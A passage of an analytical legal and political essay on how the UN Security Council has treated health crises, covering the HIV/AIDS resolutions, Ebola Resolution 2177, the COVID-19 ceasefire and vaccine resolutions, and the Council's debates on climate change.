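The Council took up HIV/AIDS again in Resolution 1983 of June 2011. The main change was its attention to the people peacekeepers were supposed to help, since in 2000 it had dealt mostly with infection among the troops. According to the Global Observatory, the Council recognised that missions could be "important contributors to an integrated response to HIV and AIDS" and called for them to make prevention and treatment part of carrying out their mandates. For example, a mission could include awareness work in its programmes for local communities.

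Pobjie notes that the Council named no threat in Resolution 1983 and used only mild verbs such as "encourages" and "invites", which strongly suggests that it was not acting under Chapter VII. She still sees an implicit finding that HIV threatened international peace and security, because the Council referred to its primary responsibility for maintaining them. This is hard to accept. Her list of Council resolutions on health crises starts in 2011 and so omits Resolution 1308, adopted in 2000, in which the Council made the same reference but also said that AIDS "may pose a risk". The Council would not have needed such careful wording if the reference amounted to a finding. The reference shows only that members thought the subject was within their remit. The Council made its first explicit finding on a disease in 2014, in response to Ebola.

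### Whether the security label helped

Scholars call what Gore did securitisation, which means presenting a problem as a security threat to justify exceptional measures. In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe saw a dilemma in it. Calling AIDS a security threat could bring attention and money that a health problem would not attract. Piot had similarly told the Council that treating AIDS as a development and security problem "dramatically changes" the resources available.

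Elbe objected that armies and intelligence services might then displace civil society, and that they have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Elbe also argued that foreign aid would come to depend on the donor's national interest, which would disadvantage countries with little strategic importance. Governments could justify treating soldiers and elites first. If officials described the illness as an overwhelming threat, they could also set back years of work to reduce stigma.

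Resolution 1308 gives little support to the first of these fears, since the Council kept to voluntary and confidential testing. There is more evidence for the fear that soldiers would be given priority. In January the Dutch ambassador had said that awareness and discipline should "start with the military", and in July the Council encouraged treatment for peacekeepers but only discussion for other patients. According to Gore, fewer than 5 per cent of Africans living with AIDS had access to even basic care at the time.

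The scholar Nana Poku, whom the Global Observatory cites, credits the resolution with leading to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS and the American relief programme PEPFAR, and with helping to avert "a crisis of unimaginable proportions". Both programmes followed within a few years, but the General Assembly also held a special session on AIDS in 2001, and drug companies had begun cutting prices before the Council voted. The January meeting, which Gore chaired and where new American money was on offer, probably did more to raise the profile of AIDS than the resolution, which had six paragraphs and focused on peacekeepers.

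### Armies, refugees and the missing collapse

The case for the label also depended on facts about armies and states. In January, Canada said that defence ministries in sub-Saharan Africa reported average infection rates of 20 to 40 per cent in their forces. It added that a third to a half of Africans working in health, education, security and the civil service were likely to die of AIDS within five to ten years. The Netherlands cited a UNAIDS report that the HIV infection rate among soldiers might be two to five times the civilian rate. Jamaica put the risk of infection in a refugee camp at six times that in the general population. Malaysia said in July that rates among combatants were as high as 50 per cent.

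Some of this was doubtful even then. Malaysia used the range of two to five times for sexually transmitted diseases in general. For HIV, the upper end could not have been right in the worst-hit countries. The president of the World Bank told the January meeting that a quarter of people aged 15 to 19 were infected in Botswana, Namibia, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and five times that rate would exceed 100 percent.

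In July, Malawi's delegate raised a different objection, to the preamble's emphasis on violence as a cause of infection. He said that the most severely affected countries, Malawi, Botswana, Zimbabwe and South Africa, had been stable. His point also weakens the claim that infection causes violence, because if AIDS readily brought down states, it should have done so in southern Africa.

Later research mostly supported his view. In *AIDS, Security and the Military in Africa*, Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae (2006) found that soldiers were not necessarily more likely to be infected than civilians, and that there was little evidence for the worst fears about armies and national security. Paul Spiegel and colleagues (2007) reviewed surveys from seven African countries affected by conflict in *The Lancet* and found no sign that war had raised infection rates across the population.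 Of twelve groups of refugee camps, nine had a lower rate than surrounding communities, two a similar rate and one a higher rate. Looking back after a decade, Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton (2010) concluded in *HIV, AIDS and security* that the links were more complicated and less certain than the early claims had suggested.

The forecasts of 2000 assumed that most infected Africans would go without drugs, but millions began treatment in the following decade. So the survival of these states does not prove that an untreated epidemic would have been harmless to them, though treatment was still rare in the early years, when armies were already supposed to be failing. The Council's cautious wording, "may pose a risk", a diplomatic compromise, has proved more accurate than the speeches. A firm finding that AIDS was a threat would have been just as lawful, since nothing in the Charter requires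 the Council to prove its facts, but it would have rested on figures that did not hold up through the decade.

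## How Resolution 2177 declared Ebola a threat, and what it required

In September 2014 the Security Council declared Ebola a threat to international peace and security, a finding it had avoided making about AIDS. Ebola causes an often fatal fever and spreads through contact with the body fluids of the sick and the dead. The outbreak began in Guinea in late 2013 and reached Liberia and Sierra Leone the following spring. By mid-September the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had counted more than 5,000 cases and 2,500 deaths.

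The United Nations' *7268e séance* (2014) records Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon telling the Council on 18 September that Ebola cases were doubling every three weeks. He said Liberia alone would soon have more cases than the world had seen in the four decades since the disease was discovered. More Liberians were dying of treatable illnesses than of Ebola, he added, because the health system was breaking down. David Nabarro, who coordinated the UN's work on the outbreak, said that cases were growing exponentially while the response was growing roughly linearly. He thought the response had to be twenty times larger, partly because any increase took one to two months to put in place.

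On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to Ban asking for a coordinated international response and for support for their economies, which other countries' trade and transport restrictions had damaged. On 2 September the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called for a large military deployment against the disease, though it normally keeps its distance from armies. Jackson Niamah, who led a team at an MSF treatment centre in Monrovia, told the Council by video link that people were sitting at the gates "literally begging for their lives".

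### Three days from draft to vote

The United States held the Council's presidency in September 2014. Its ambassador, Samantha Power, proposed an emergency meeting while members were discussing the UN peacekeeping mission in Liberia, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis* (2014). The United States circulated a draft late on 15 September. Council members held one round of negotiations, and the United States and Russia then negotiated separately. The draft went "under silence", meaning it would stand unless a member objected by a deadline. The Council adopted it unanimously on 18 September as Resolution 2177.

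Accounts differ on how many governments co-sponsored Resolution 2177. The American representative told the meeting that there were 130, the most ever for a Council resolution, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). Wilson also gives 130, while Scrip's *Ebola*, a report in the pharmaceutical trade press, gives 134. The 130 figure is more reliable because it appears in the official account of the meeting. Late signatures might explain the other four.

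Co-sponsors have no legal role, since a draft needs only nine votes and no veto to pass. But if general acceptance by UN members helps to show what "international peace and security" means, 130 sponsors are good evidence that the phrase can cover a disease. Colombia, which was not on the Council, accepted that the outbreak could erode stability in some of the affected countries but denied that it was a threat to international peace and security in general. Wilson notes that hardly anyone else took this view. The governments most affected had asked for help, which removed most of the worry about sovereignty that had surrounded the AIDS resolution.

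### From infection to unrest

In the preamble to Resolution 2177, the Council found that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. This finding covers only the scale of that outbreak and leaves open whether a smaller outbreak, or another disease, would qualify.

The Council gave its reasons in the clause before this finding. It said the outbreak was already undermining the stability of the worst-hit countries and, unless contained, might lead to "further instances of civil unrest", social tensions and a worse political and security climate. The countries could also lose what they had gained from peacebuilding, the work of preventing a return to war.

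Speakers at the meeting described how this might happen. Liberia's representative said that before the outbreak his government had been trying to find work for young people, some of them former fighters, and to reform the security services. Ebola had drawn attention away from both. In the World Bank's worst case, Liberia's economy would go from growing 6.8 per cent a year to shrinking 4.9 per cent. Margaret Chan, the head of WHO, said that in some areas hunger had become a greater worry than the virus. In Lofa County, once Liberia's breadbasket, nearly 170 farmers and family members had died and the fields lay abandoned.

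Wilson finds six considerations in these debates: the complexity of the crisis, its economic effects, the harm to health and food supplies, the risk of spread to other countries, the shared interest in stopping it, and the danger to peacebuilding. Most would apply to any severe epidemic in a poor country. The danger to peacebuilding is more specific to Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had both come out of civil wars about a decade earlier and where the Council had sent peacekeepers. On 15 September, before anyone had seen the American draft, the Council postponed a planned reduction of the force in Liberia. The peacebuilding argument fits Guinea less well, since it had not had a civil war.

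The reasoning was therefore partly a forecast, as it had been for AIDS, although this time the Council stated its conclusion without an "if" or a "may". None of the three countries went back to war, but this does not show the forecast was wrong, because the forecast was about an uncontained epidemic and this one was contained.

Lawyers who favour a broad idea of peace have cited the resolution in support of their view. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* (2016), Ilja Richard Pavone argues that the Council embraced human security. The clause determining the threat gives his reading some support, since it mentions only the outbreak and no violence. But the Council's stated reasons concerned instability, and it did not say that thousands of deaths would have been enough on their own to constitute a threat.

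### What the Council asked for

Travel was the most contested subject in the resolution's thirteen operative paragraphs. Several governments had closed their borders to the three affected countries, and airlines had stopped flying there, which made it harder for health workers and supplies to get in. In paragraph 4 the Council called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions that isolated the affected countries. It also called on airlines and shipping companies to maintain their links with those countries.

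The Council asked states in paragraph 7 for field hospitals, laboratories, trained staff and aircraft, including flights to evacuate patients. In paragraph 10 it called for repatriation, treatment and financial arrangements for foreign health workers, who would be reluctant to go unless someone would bring them home if they fell ill. It also encouraged the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone to speed up diagnosis, isolation and public education.

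In paragraph 9, the Council "urges" states to implement WHO's temporary recommendations on Ebola. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease, WHO's director-general can issue these recommendations after declaring a public health emergency of international concern. Chan had done so in August, and she had advised against general bans on travel and trade. Burci and Quirin (2014), who were both lawyers at WHO, explain in *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* that such recommendations do not bind states, though a government that goes further than WHO advises must justify doing so. The Council's urging added political weight to the recommendations but left them voluntary.

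The four-step test gives an uneven result. The resolution uses the Council's firmest phrase, that the outbreak "constitutes a threat", but does not mention Chapter VII. Its verbs are "encourages", "calls on", "urges" and "requests", and it uses "decides" only for the Council to "remain seized of the matter", meaning to keep it on the agenda. The addressees include all member states, but also WHO and private companies, which have made no promise under Article 25. "Calls on" can introduce a duty, as in the Namibia case, but here it appears among milder verbs and the Council cited no article of the Charter. A government that kept its border closed therefore broke no obligation under the resolution.

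### The dispute over the legal basis

Lawyers place the resolution under different parts of the Charter because it makes a firm finding but follows it with soft requests. Burci and Quirin think the finding "points to Chapter VII", but note that it appears only in the preamble and that no enforcement followed. Wilson and Pavone treat it as a finding of a threat to the peace under Article 39, and *The Human Security Dimensions of Ebola* treats it as a finding under Chapter VII.

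Opinio Juris' *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola*, a blog post from the day of the vote, says instead that the Council acted under Chapter VI, "apparently due to concerns from Russia". The separate American and Russian talks make this plausible as an account of the negotiations. But it is weak evidence for the legal basis, because the claim is hedged with "apparently" and the resolution mentions neither Chapter VI nor Chapter VII. If Russia wanted to keep enforcement out, omitting "Chapter VII" and every binding verb would have satisfied it.

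| Reading | Who holds it | What the Council could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Article 39 finding, followed by recommendations | Burci and Quirin, broadly; Wilson on the finding | Order measures under Article 41 without a new finding |
| Article 39 finding, followed by provisional measures under Article 40 | Pavone | The same, and it would have to take account of any failure to comply |
| Chapter VI | Opinio Juris | Recommend; it would need a finding before it could order sanctions |
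| General responsibility under Article 24 | Pobjie | Perhaps take binding decisions, but not impose sanctions without a further finding |

The Article 39 reading is the most convincing. That article allows recommendations as well as binding measures, so a resolution containing a determination and recommendations fits it exactly. Chapter VI is not needed to explain the soft verbs. Article 34, in Chapter VI, also covers determinations, but only of whether a dispute or situation is "likely to endanger" peace, and the Council used stronger words. Pavone's use of Article 40 is harder to defend because provisional measures are addressed to "the parties concerned", and an epidemic has no parties in the usual sense.

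The choice between these readings made no difference to what governments had to do in 2014, because the paragraphs addressed to states were recommendations on every reading. If the Council had later ordered states to lift border closures, it would at most have needed to make a second finding in the same resolution as the order. The choice matters more as a precedent. On the Article 39 reading, the Council has already accepted that a natural event in countries at peace can allow it to use its enforcement powers, whereas on the Chapter VI reading it has accepted only that it may discuss such an event and make recommendations. A government that fears enforcement in a later case therefore has good reason to prefer the Chapter VI reading.

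Burci and Quirin doubt that enforcement would have been much use, since there was no "target" to direct it against. This is true of sanctions in the usual sense, but the governments that had closed their borders were identifiable, and so were the airlines they regulated. The Council could have used Article 41 to require all states to permit flights carrying medical staff and supplies. Ten years earlier, a panel of experts convened by the Secretary-General had suggested a more intrusive use of Chapter VII, in which the Council would work with WHO to enforce quarantine. The Council therefore had orders it could have given in 2014, but it probably did not want to give them.

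### Who created UNMEER

The UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) was the organisation's first emergency health mission. The Security Council creates peacekeeping missions, but it did not create UNMEER, and Resolution 2177 does not mention it.

Ban himself decided to create the mission, UNMEER. He announced it in identical letters dated 17 September to the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, and described it to the Council the next day, before the vote. The mission was to stop the outbreak, treat the infected, keep essential services running, preserve stability and prevent further outbreaks. Many speakers at the meeting welcomed the plan. In the resolution, the Council asked Ban to help speed up the work of UN bodies, and welcomed his appointment of Nabarro and of Anthony Banbury, who became head of UNMEER.

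On 19 September the General Assembly adopted Resolution 69/1, which asked the Secretary-General to act promptly on his intention to set up the mission. As the Global Observatory says, the Secretary-General created the mission and the Assembly's resolution formalised it. The Assembly also controls the UN's budget. The Council gave political support, which may have helped Ban act quickly, but he did not need a finding of a threat to the peace to set up the mission.

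UNMEER had a hard start. Its staff had to build a new kind of mission in the middle of an epidemic, under the UN's ordinary rules on hiring and purchasing. In Sierra Leone, British officials at first preferred to work directly with parts of the government and with charities, although Britain, a permanent Council member, had voted for Resolution 2177. Relations improved in 2015, and the UN closed the mission at the end of that July.

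### Money, flights and the course of the epidemic

Pavone credits the resolution with bringing more resources and worldwide attention, but this is hard to establish because the largest donors announced their commitments before the Council made its finding. The European Union announced a collective commitment on Monday 15 September. On Tuesday President Obama said that the United States would send 3,000 troops, and on Wednesday Britain announced its support for 700 treatment beds in Sierra Leone. The Council voted on Thursday, and the United States and Britain, both permanent members, voted for the resolution.

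The meeting probably raised some money. The UN had just estimated its needs at nearly $1 billion for six months, and many delegates announced new pledges at the meeting. The American government used its presidency of the Council to press for more, and Obama and Power telephoned other heads of state. A meeting of the same size with a weaker resolution might have raised as much, and nobody seems to have identified a donor who gave because the resolution used the word "threat".

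Compliance on travel was poor. Writing two months after the vote, Burci and Quirin described compliance with WHO's recommendations as uneven, especially on border closures and the suspension of commercial flights. In late October Australia, an elected member that had voted for the resolution, stopped processing visa applications from the affected countries, and Canada took a similar step soon afterwards. Some airlines kept flying, which was very important because their aircraft brought in doctors and supplies. The Council's appeal may have helped to persuade them. Ghana had already agreed before the vote to let a UN air shuttle between Monrovia and Accra resume, and the Council thanked it in the resolution.

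The epidemic slowed sooner than the speakers had feared. Wilson gives 9,911 cases on 22 October, so the total had not quite doubled in the five weeks since mid-September. The total then took about twelve weeks to pass 21,700, when at the pace Ban described it would have reached roughly 160,000. The reported figures missed many patients, and laboratories were overwhelmed in the autumn, so undercounting may explain part of the early slowdown.

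If the slowdown was real, the Council can have done little to start it. Nabarro estimated that new help took one to two months to have any effect, so most of what governments promised in mid-September would have arrived between mid-October and mid-November. Safer burials, changes in how families cared for the sick, and the work of people already there are likelier causes of the first improvement. The later help may well have shortened the epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people before it ended in 2016. But much of that help would have come without the resolution, and nobody knows how much difference the resolution made.

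### Ebola in a war zone

The Council returned to Ebola on 30 October 2018, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 2439. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had declared an outbreak on 1 August in North Kivu, an eastern province where dozens of armed groups were fighting. In September an attack on the town of Beni forced health teams to suspend their work for several days. Congolese officials blamed the Allied Democratic Forces, one of these armed groups.

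In Resolution 2439 the Council did not repeat its 2014 finding that Ebola was a threat to the peace. It condemned the attacks by armed groups that were jeopardising the response, and insisted on safe and unhindered access for medical and aid workers. The Council was concerned that fighting would let the virus spread. During the West African outbreak, it had feared that the disease would cause conflict.

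The Council did not legally need to find that Ebola was a threat when it adopted Resolution 2439 on the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. In March of that year, before the outbreak, it had again determined that the situation in the country was a threat to international peace and security, and had renewed the mandate of a large peacekeeping force under Chapter VII. It could also condemn the armed groups there, whereas in 2014 it had nobody to condemn. The outbreak lasted almost two years and killed more than 2,200 people, many fewer than in West Africa but more than in any other earlier Ebola outbreak. Because the Council already had a war to act on, Resolution 2439 is weak evidence about whether it would again call a disease a threat in a country at peace.

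## How the COVID-19 ceasefire demand in Resolution 2532 was made, and what came of it

WHO called the COVID-19 outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Twelve days later, Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a ceasefire in every war so that aid and health workers could get through. The Security Council adopted its first resolution on COVID-19 on 1 July, a hundred days after his appeal, whereas it had taken three days to agree on its Ebola resolution in 2014. By the time the Council voted, WHO had counted more than 10 million cases and 503,862 deaths, according to UN News' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN's global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020).

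### A hundred days

The Council's first attempt came before the appeal, on 18 March, when Estonia, an elected member, proposed a press statement. China and South Africa questioned whether the pandemic had anything to do with international peace and security. At about the same time, President Macron of France began talks among the permanent members on a worldwide ceasefire. The talks soon stalled over the origins and name of the virus, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020). The United States at first wanted any text to say "Wuhan virus", while China wanted to keep out all criticism of its handling of the disease, as *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020), by the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group, explains.

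The elected members then negotiated a Tunisian draft on their own, but disagreed about sanctions. On 26 March Guterres had suggested waiving sanctions that hampered countries' response to the virus, and South Africa wanted the draft to include this. European members replied that the United States would never accept it, and they worried about the European Union's own sanctions. South Africa blocked the text until Belgium and Germany accepted the passage, though those two expected the permanent members to remove it.

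Nine of the ten elected members, all except South Africa, had asked Guterres to brief the Council on 9 April. He said the pandemic posed a significant threat to international peace and security. Pobjie notes that the dangers Guterres listed included a loss of trust in governments, tension over elections, terrorist attacks while attention was elsewhere and a higher risk of bioterrorism. Pavone's *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* describes Guterres as acting under Article 99, but a Secretary-General does not need that article to speak when members have invited him.

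France eventually got China and the United States to agree on the name COVID-19, and on 23 April it presented a joint draft with Tunisia. But on 14 April President Trump had halted American funding for WHO pending a review of its handling of the pandemic, and his diplomats now refused any mention of the agency. China insisted on one. It could cite earlier Council resolutions on disease that named WHO, and according to Crisis Group it also saw a chance to embarrass the United States. Neither government objected to the ceasefire itself. The Americans even offered to withdraw all their other amendments, including language on "transparency" apparently aimed at China, if the resolution did not mention WHO.

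On 7 May France and Tunisia circulated a compromise text that referred only to "specialized health agencies". They used the silence procedure, under which a text is agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. They believed the United States would accept it. American and Chinese officials in New York had been ready to accept the text, but Washington overruled its diplomats and the United States objected.

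Some members had wanted to force a vote in early May to see whether China or the United States would really use its veto, but France and Tunisia declined, so this was never tested. The United States could have vetoed a draft that referred to WHO. Pavone thinks the drafters could have kept the reference however the United States voted, because in his view the veto applies to decisions and not to recommendations. He is wrong, because Article 27(3) itself refers to "decisions under Chapter VI", where most of what the Council can adopt is a recommendation, so the word covers both. It is much less certain that the United States would have cast a lone veto against a ceasefire in a pandemic.

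In late June France and Tunisia proposed that the Council say it had "considered" a General Assembly resolution of 2 April, which acknowledged WHO's crucial role. The United States agreed, and then China did, which ended the quarrel. Resolution 2532 therefore refers to WHO only indirectly, through the Assembly resolution. Russia complained at the last moment that the Americans had weakened a phrase about Guterres's proposals from "welcoming" to "recognizing", but it submitted no amendment. Members voted in writing because of the pandemic, and all fifteen voted in favour.

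### What the Council demanded

In paragraph 1 the Council "demands" a general and immediate cessation of hostilities "in all situations on its agenda". This includes the wars in Syria, Yemen and Libya, but not the communist insurgency in the Philippines, which the Council has never taken up. In paragraph 2 the Council "calls upon" the parties to all armed conflicts, whether or not they are on the agenda, to observe a humanitarian pause of at least 90 consecutive days for aid deliveries and medical evacuations. The French and Tunisian draft originally asked for 30 days, which some members thought too short to be of use.

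Paragraph 3 exempts military operations against Islamic State, al-Qaida, the Al Nusra Front and other terrorist groups listed by the Council from both the ceasefire and the pause. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had made clear that they would not accept a text that restricted their counter-terrorism operations. The paragraph names no state, so any government could go on fighting if it claimed that its target was on the list. Goodwin (2022), in *The UN Security Council and Non-Traditional Security Threats*, nevertheless describes the exception as covering only American and Russian operations.

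Most of the resolution's remaining paragraphs concern the UN's own work. The Council asked Guterres to report on the response in countries at war and to have peacekeepers help host countries contain the virus.

On the four-step test, the result for Resolution 2532 is almost the reverse of the one for Ebola. The resolution uses the weaker phrase "likely to endanger", but its verb, "demands", is stronger because it does not sound like a request. As with Ebola, the Council did not mention Chapter VII. The addressee is a problem because paragraph 1 does not name one, and many of the fighters it concerns belong to armed groups, not states.

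### Recommendation or order

Pavone reads the whole resolution as a recommendation under Article 36(1), in Chapter VI. He considers this evident from the verbs "demands" and "calls upon", but it is hard to see how "demands" supports that reading. Goodwin points out that the Council can use Article 36 to ask states not to make a situation worse, and that members must consider such a request in good faith even though it is only a recommendation.

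Pobjie accepts Article 36 as one likely basis for the demand and Article 24(1) as the other. Under her general argument about Article 24(1), the demand could be binding. She quotes Thomas Giegerich, who wrote a commentary on Article 36 and observed that many resolutions outside Chapter VII recommend neither a method nor terms of settlement, so they can rest only on Article 24. Resolution 2532 fits this description well, because pausing every war at once does not settle any of them.

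The factors that the ICJ listed in its Namibia opinion give mixed evidence on whether the demand was binding. The wording supports Pobjie, because the Council demanded the ceasefire but only called for the pause, and drafters who used two verbs in consecutive paragraphs presumably meant a difference. The negotiating history also supports her, because three permanent members insisted on an exception for their counter-terrorism operations, which they would hardly have needed if they thought they could ignore the demand. But a government may also want an exception simply to avoid embarrassment. The Council invoked no article of the Charter and set no penalty for fighting on, which counts against her view. Belgium also described the resolution at a Council briefing in September as having "called for" a ceasefire.

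The demand could also arguably rest on Article 40, on provisional measures, but the Council had avoided the finding of a threat to the peace that normally precedes action under Chapter VII. The demand was probably a recommendation in forceful language. A government could make a respectable argument that it was an order, but none seems to have tried.

### Why a deadlier disease got weaker words

By July 2020 COVID-19 had killed about two hundred times as many people as Ebola had when the Council declared Ebola a threat to the peace, yet the Council called the pandemic only "likely to endanger" peace. Pavone concludes from this that the pandemic had not reached the threshold for a threat under Article 39. But the phrase was wording that fifteen governments could agree on, not a measurement of the pandemic against that threshold. Security Council Report describes disputes over the virus's name,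 WHO, sanctions and counter-terrorism, but none over this phrase, so the reasons for it have to be inferred.

Politics probably explains most of why the Council made no firm finding that COVID-19 was a threat to the peace. China had worked with the United States when it led the response to Ebola in 2014, but by 2020 the two countries were blaming each other. COVID-19 had also spread to every inhabited continent and to the permanent members' own territory, and a firm finding would have raised the question of who was responsible for the threat. China had an obvious reason to avoid that question, and it had doubted at the outset that the subject belonged in the Council.

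The Council also had less to offer against COVID-19 than against Ebola. It already had peacekeepers in Liberia when Ebola arrived there, but the UN had little or no presence in Iran and Italy, which COVID-19 hit early. Tunisia first imagined a broad resolution on medical training and vaccine development. According to Crisis Group, most diplomats thought this went beyond security, and one European official warned the Council not to "bite off more than it can chew". The ceasefire appealed to them because stopping wars was plainly the Council's job.

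Resolution 2532 also claims less about cause and effect than the Ebola resolution, in which the Council predicted civil unrest if the disease went unchecked. Guterres had made the same prediction about COVID-19, but the Council did not repeat it. It wrote that violence could make the pandemic worse, that the pandemic could add to the suffering in existing wars, and that countries recovering from war might lose what they had gained. These are good reasons to want a ceasefire, but only the last comes close to explaining how a virus would cause a conflict, and the number of deaths did not make up for the missing explanation.

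### The truces of spring 2020

Guterres's appeal did better at first than many people had expected. By early April the UN had counted eleven countries where conflict parties had acknowledged it, but acknowledging it committed them to very little. *Call Unanswered* (2020), by the conflict-data organisation ACLED, examined 43 countries with at least 50 violent events that year and found only ten where anyone had welcomed the appeal or declared a ceasefire by 13 May. Its account of individual wars shows that the early promises faded quickly.

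| Conflict | What the parties announced | What followed by mid-May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Government ceasefire on 18 March; communist rebels' ceasefire on 26 March | The government let its ceasefire lapse in April, and fighting reached its highest level of the year |
| Colombia | The National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group, promised a one-month ceasefire from 1 April | One clash in April, with a criminal gang; the group refused a permanent ceasefire |
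| Cameroon | One separatist group declared a 14-day ceasefire on 22 March | The largest separatist group refused to join, and the government announced no truce |
| Yemen | The Saudi-led coalition began a two-week ceasefire on 9 April | The Houthis refused, and the coalition carried out hundreds of air strikes |
| Thailand | The main separatist group said on 3 April that it would stop its activities | No separatist violence until a police raid on 30 April |
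| Libya | Both sides welcomed calls for a truce on 18 and 21 March | Fighting increased |

Several of these cannot be credited to Guterres. By ACLED's dates, the Philippine government, the Cameroonian separatists and both sides in Libya had acted before he spoke on 23 March, and the Thai group did not mention the UN. Where violence did fall, ACLED often found another explanation. In Afghanistan, for example, violence had begun to fall before the outbreak, as the Taliban and the United States neared their February agreement.

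A longer count by researchers in Edinburgh had similar results. *Pandemic Pauses* (Wise, Badanjak and colleagues, 2021) recorded 25 ceasefires in 17 countries between March 2020 and March 2021. Only 12 mentioned COVID-19, and only 6 involved an agreement between opposing sides. Some extended older truces that were about to expire. Nobody had kept comparable records for earlier years, so the researchers could not tell whether there were more ceasefires than usual in 2020.

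### What the resolution changed

Most of the truces declared in response to the appeal dated from March and April, so a resolution adopted in July cannot have caused them. A month after the vote, Crisis Group judged the practical effects of Resolution 2532 to be "all but nil". It found one warring party, again Colombia's ELN, that had cited the resolution when offering to stop fighting. The Colombian government rejected the offer.

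UN officials gave the Council much the same account on 9 September, three weeks before the 90 days ended. The United Nations' *Weakest, Most Fragile States Will Be Those Worst Affected by COVID-19* records the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, saying that many truces had expired without renewal and that little had improved on the ground. The head of peacekeeping said threats to civilians had not decreased in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Mali. Belgium named Libya, Syria, Yemen and Afghanistan as worrying cases. Later that month Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

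Some agreements followed the resolution. The Edinburgh count includes a ceasefire that Libya's two main armies signed in October 2020. But the assault on Tripoli had failed by June, and that defeat is a more likely cause of the ceasefire than the resolution.

The usual explanation for the failure is the delay, which Pobjie thinks "vastly diminished" the resolution's impact. The dates fit this explanation only in part. The Philippine government's ceasefire lapsed in mid-April and the ELN's at the end of that month, so the Council would have been too late for both even if the United States had accepted the compromise of 7 May. To act before either lapsed, the Council would have had to adopt a resolution within about three weeks of the appeal, while the permanent members were arguing about the name of the disease and the elected members about sanctions. Crisis Group, which had urged a quick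 resolution, conceded that there were strong reasons to doubt that even this would have preserved the truces.

Pavone also blames the legal form, arguing that an act under Article 40, backed by a threat of sanctions, would have suited the purpose better. Such an act would have given the Council a way to follow up, but there is little sign that anyone kept fighting because the demand was not binding. Armed groups and governments weighed what they would lose by pausing. The Taliban stood to gain from pressing a weakened government, and the Colombian government saw no advantage in the ELN's offer. To change such calculations, the Council would have had to pressure particular parties in particular wars, and its members were already divided over most of those wars.

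### Vaccines and Resolution 2565

The Council agreed on its second pandemic resolution much more easily. Britain circulated a draft on 18 February 2021, a month after President Biden took office, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 26 February as Resolution 2565. Crisis Group's *A Fresh Chance for the Security Council to Tackle COVID-19* (2021) credits a "Biden effect". The new administration was rejoining WHO, and the Council could now refer to the agency's "key leadership role". All fifteen members co-sponsored the text. Security Council Report's *COVID-19* (2022) gives 115 co-sponsoring states, the third-highest number for any Council resolution, while Lederer's Associated Press article *UN urges warring parties to halt fighting for vaccinations* (2021) gives 112.

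The Council kept the phrase "likely to endanger" and repeated its ceasefire demand. In 2020 it had called upon fighters to observe a humanitarian pause, but now it demanded one so that health workers could deliver vaccines. It also invited richer countries to donate doses. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Calls for Increased Global Cooperation to Facilitate COVID-19 Vaccine Access* (2021), the Council said it intended to review cases in which fighting impeded vaccination and to consider "what further measures may be necessary". This was the closest it came to threatening enforcement during the pandemic, though Crisis Group thought coercion extremely unlikely.

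A pause for vaccination was at least a realistic request. Aid agencies had arranged such pauses since the 1980s, and in 2005 more than 5 million children in Sudan received polio vaccine during three days of truce that the UN had negotiated. Studies of these pauses mostly find that they work best when the people on the ground set the terms, which leaves the Council a supporting role.

In the first weeks there was little vaccination to support, because the vaccines had not arrived. Council members discussed the resolution in closed meetings in July and December 2021. By late March 2022 Yemen and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had received enough doses for only 4 per cent of their people, and South Sudan for 8 per cent, though vaccines were by then plentiful worldwide. War made deliveries harder in all three countries. But Burundi, which had no major war at the time, had received enough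 for just 3 per cent, so fighting was not the only obstacle. Security Council Report also points to weak health systems, too few health workers and reluctance to be vaccinated, none of which a ceasefire would have removed.

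## Why the Council has not declared climate change a threat

The Council has never found that climate change is a threat to the peace. At its first debate on the subject, in 2007, small island states asked it to treat rising seas as a danger to their security. The Council first voted on a draft resolution devoted to climate change in December 2021. Ireland and Niger had written the draft, and Russia vetoed it.

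### What the islands asked for

Britain called the Council's first debate on climate change, held on 17 April 2007. Security Council Report's *Energy, Security and Climate* likened the proposal for the debate to the American initiative on AIDS in January 2000, because both raised the question of whether the Council was the right place to discuss the subject. The British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, argued that drought and crop failure could intensify competition for food, water and energy, and that flooding, disease and famine could cause migration on an unprecedented scale.

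Papua New Guinea's representative, speaking for the Pacific islands, said that climate change threatened small islands no less than guns and bombs threatened large nations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change on Peace* (2007). He wanted the Council to keep the subject under continuous review and to consider what happens to a state's sovereignty and legal rights when it loses its land, but he did not want it to negotiate cuts in emissions.

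Pakistan, on behalf of the developing countries in the Group of 77, replied that economic and social questions belonged to the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. China wanted the meeting to be an exception, with no outcome document and no follow-up, and South Africa welcomed Britain's assurance that there would be no outcome. But not all developing countries agreed. Ghana said that herders were arming themselves with assault rifles against farmers as the Sahara spread, and Congo wanted the Council to warn of the danger and leave the strategy to others.

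Germany called a second debate on 20 July 2011. The president of Nauru, speaking for a group of small island states, asked members to recognise formally that climate change was a threat to international peace and security, and to request a special representative on the subject. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon agreed that it was a threat, but only the Council can make a finding. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, called it "pathetic" that members had been unable all week to agree even that climate change could affect peace.

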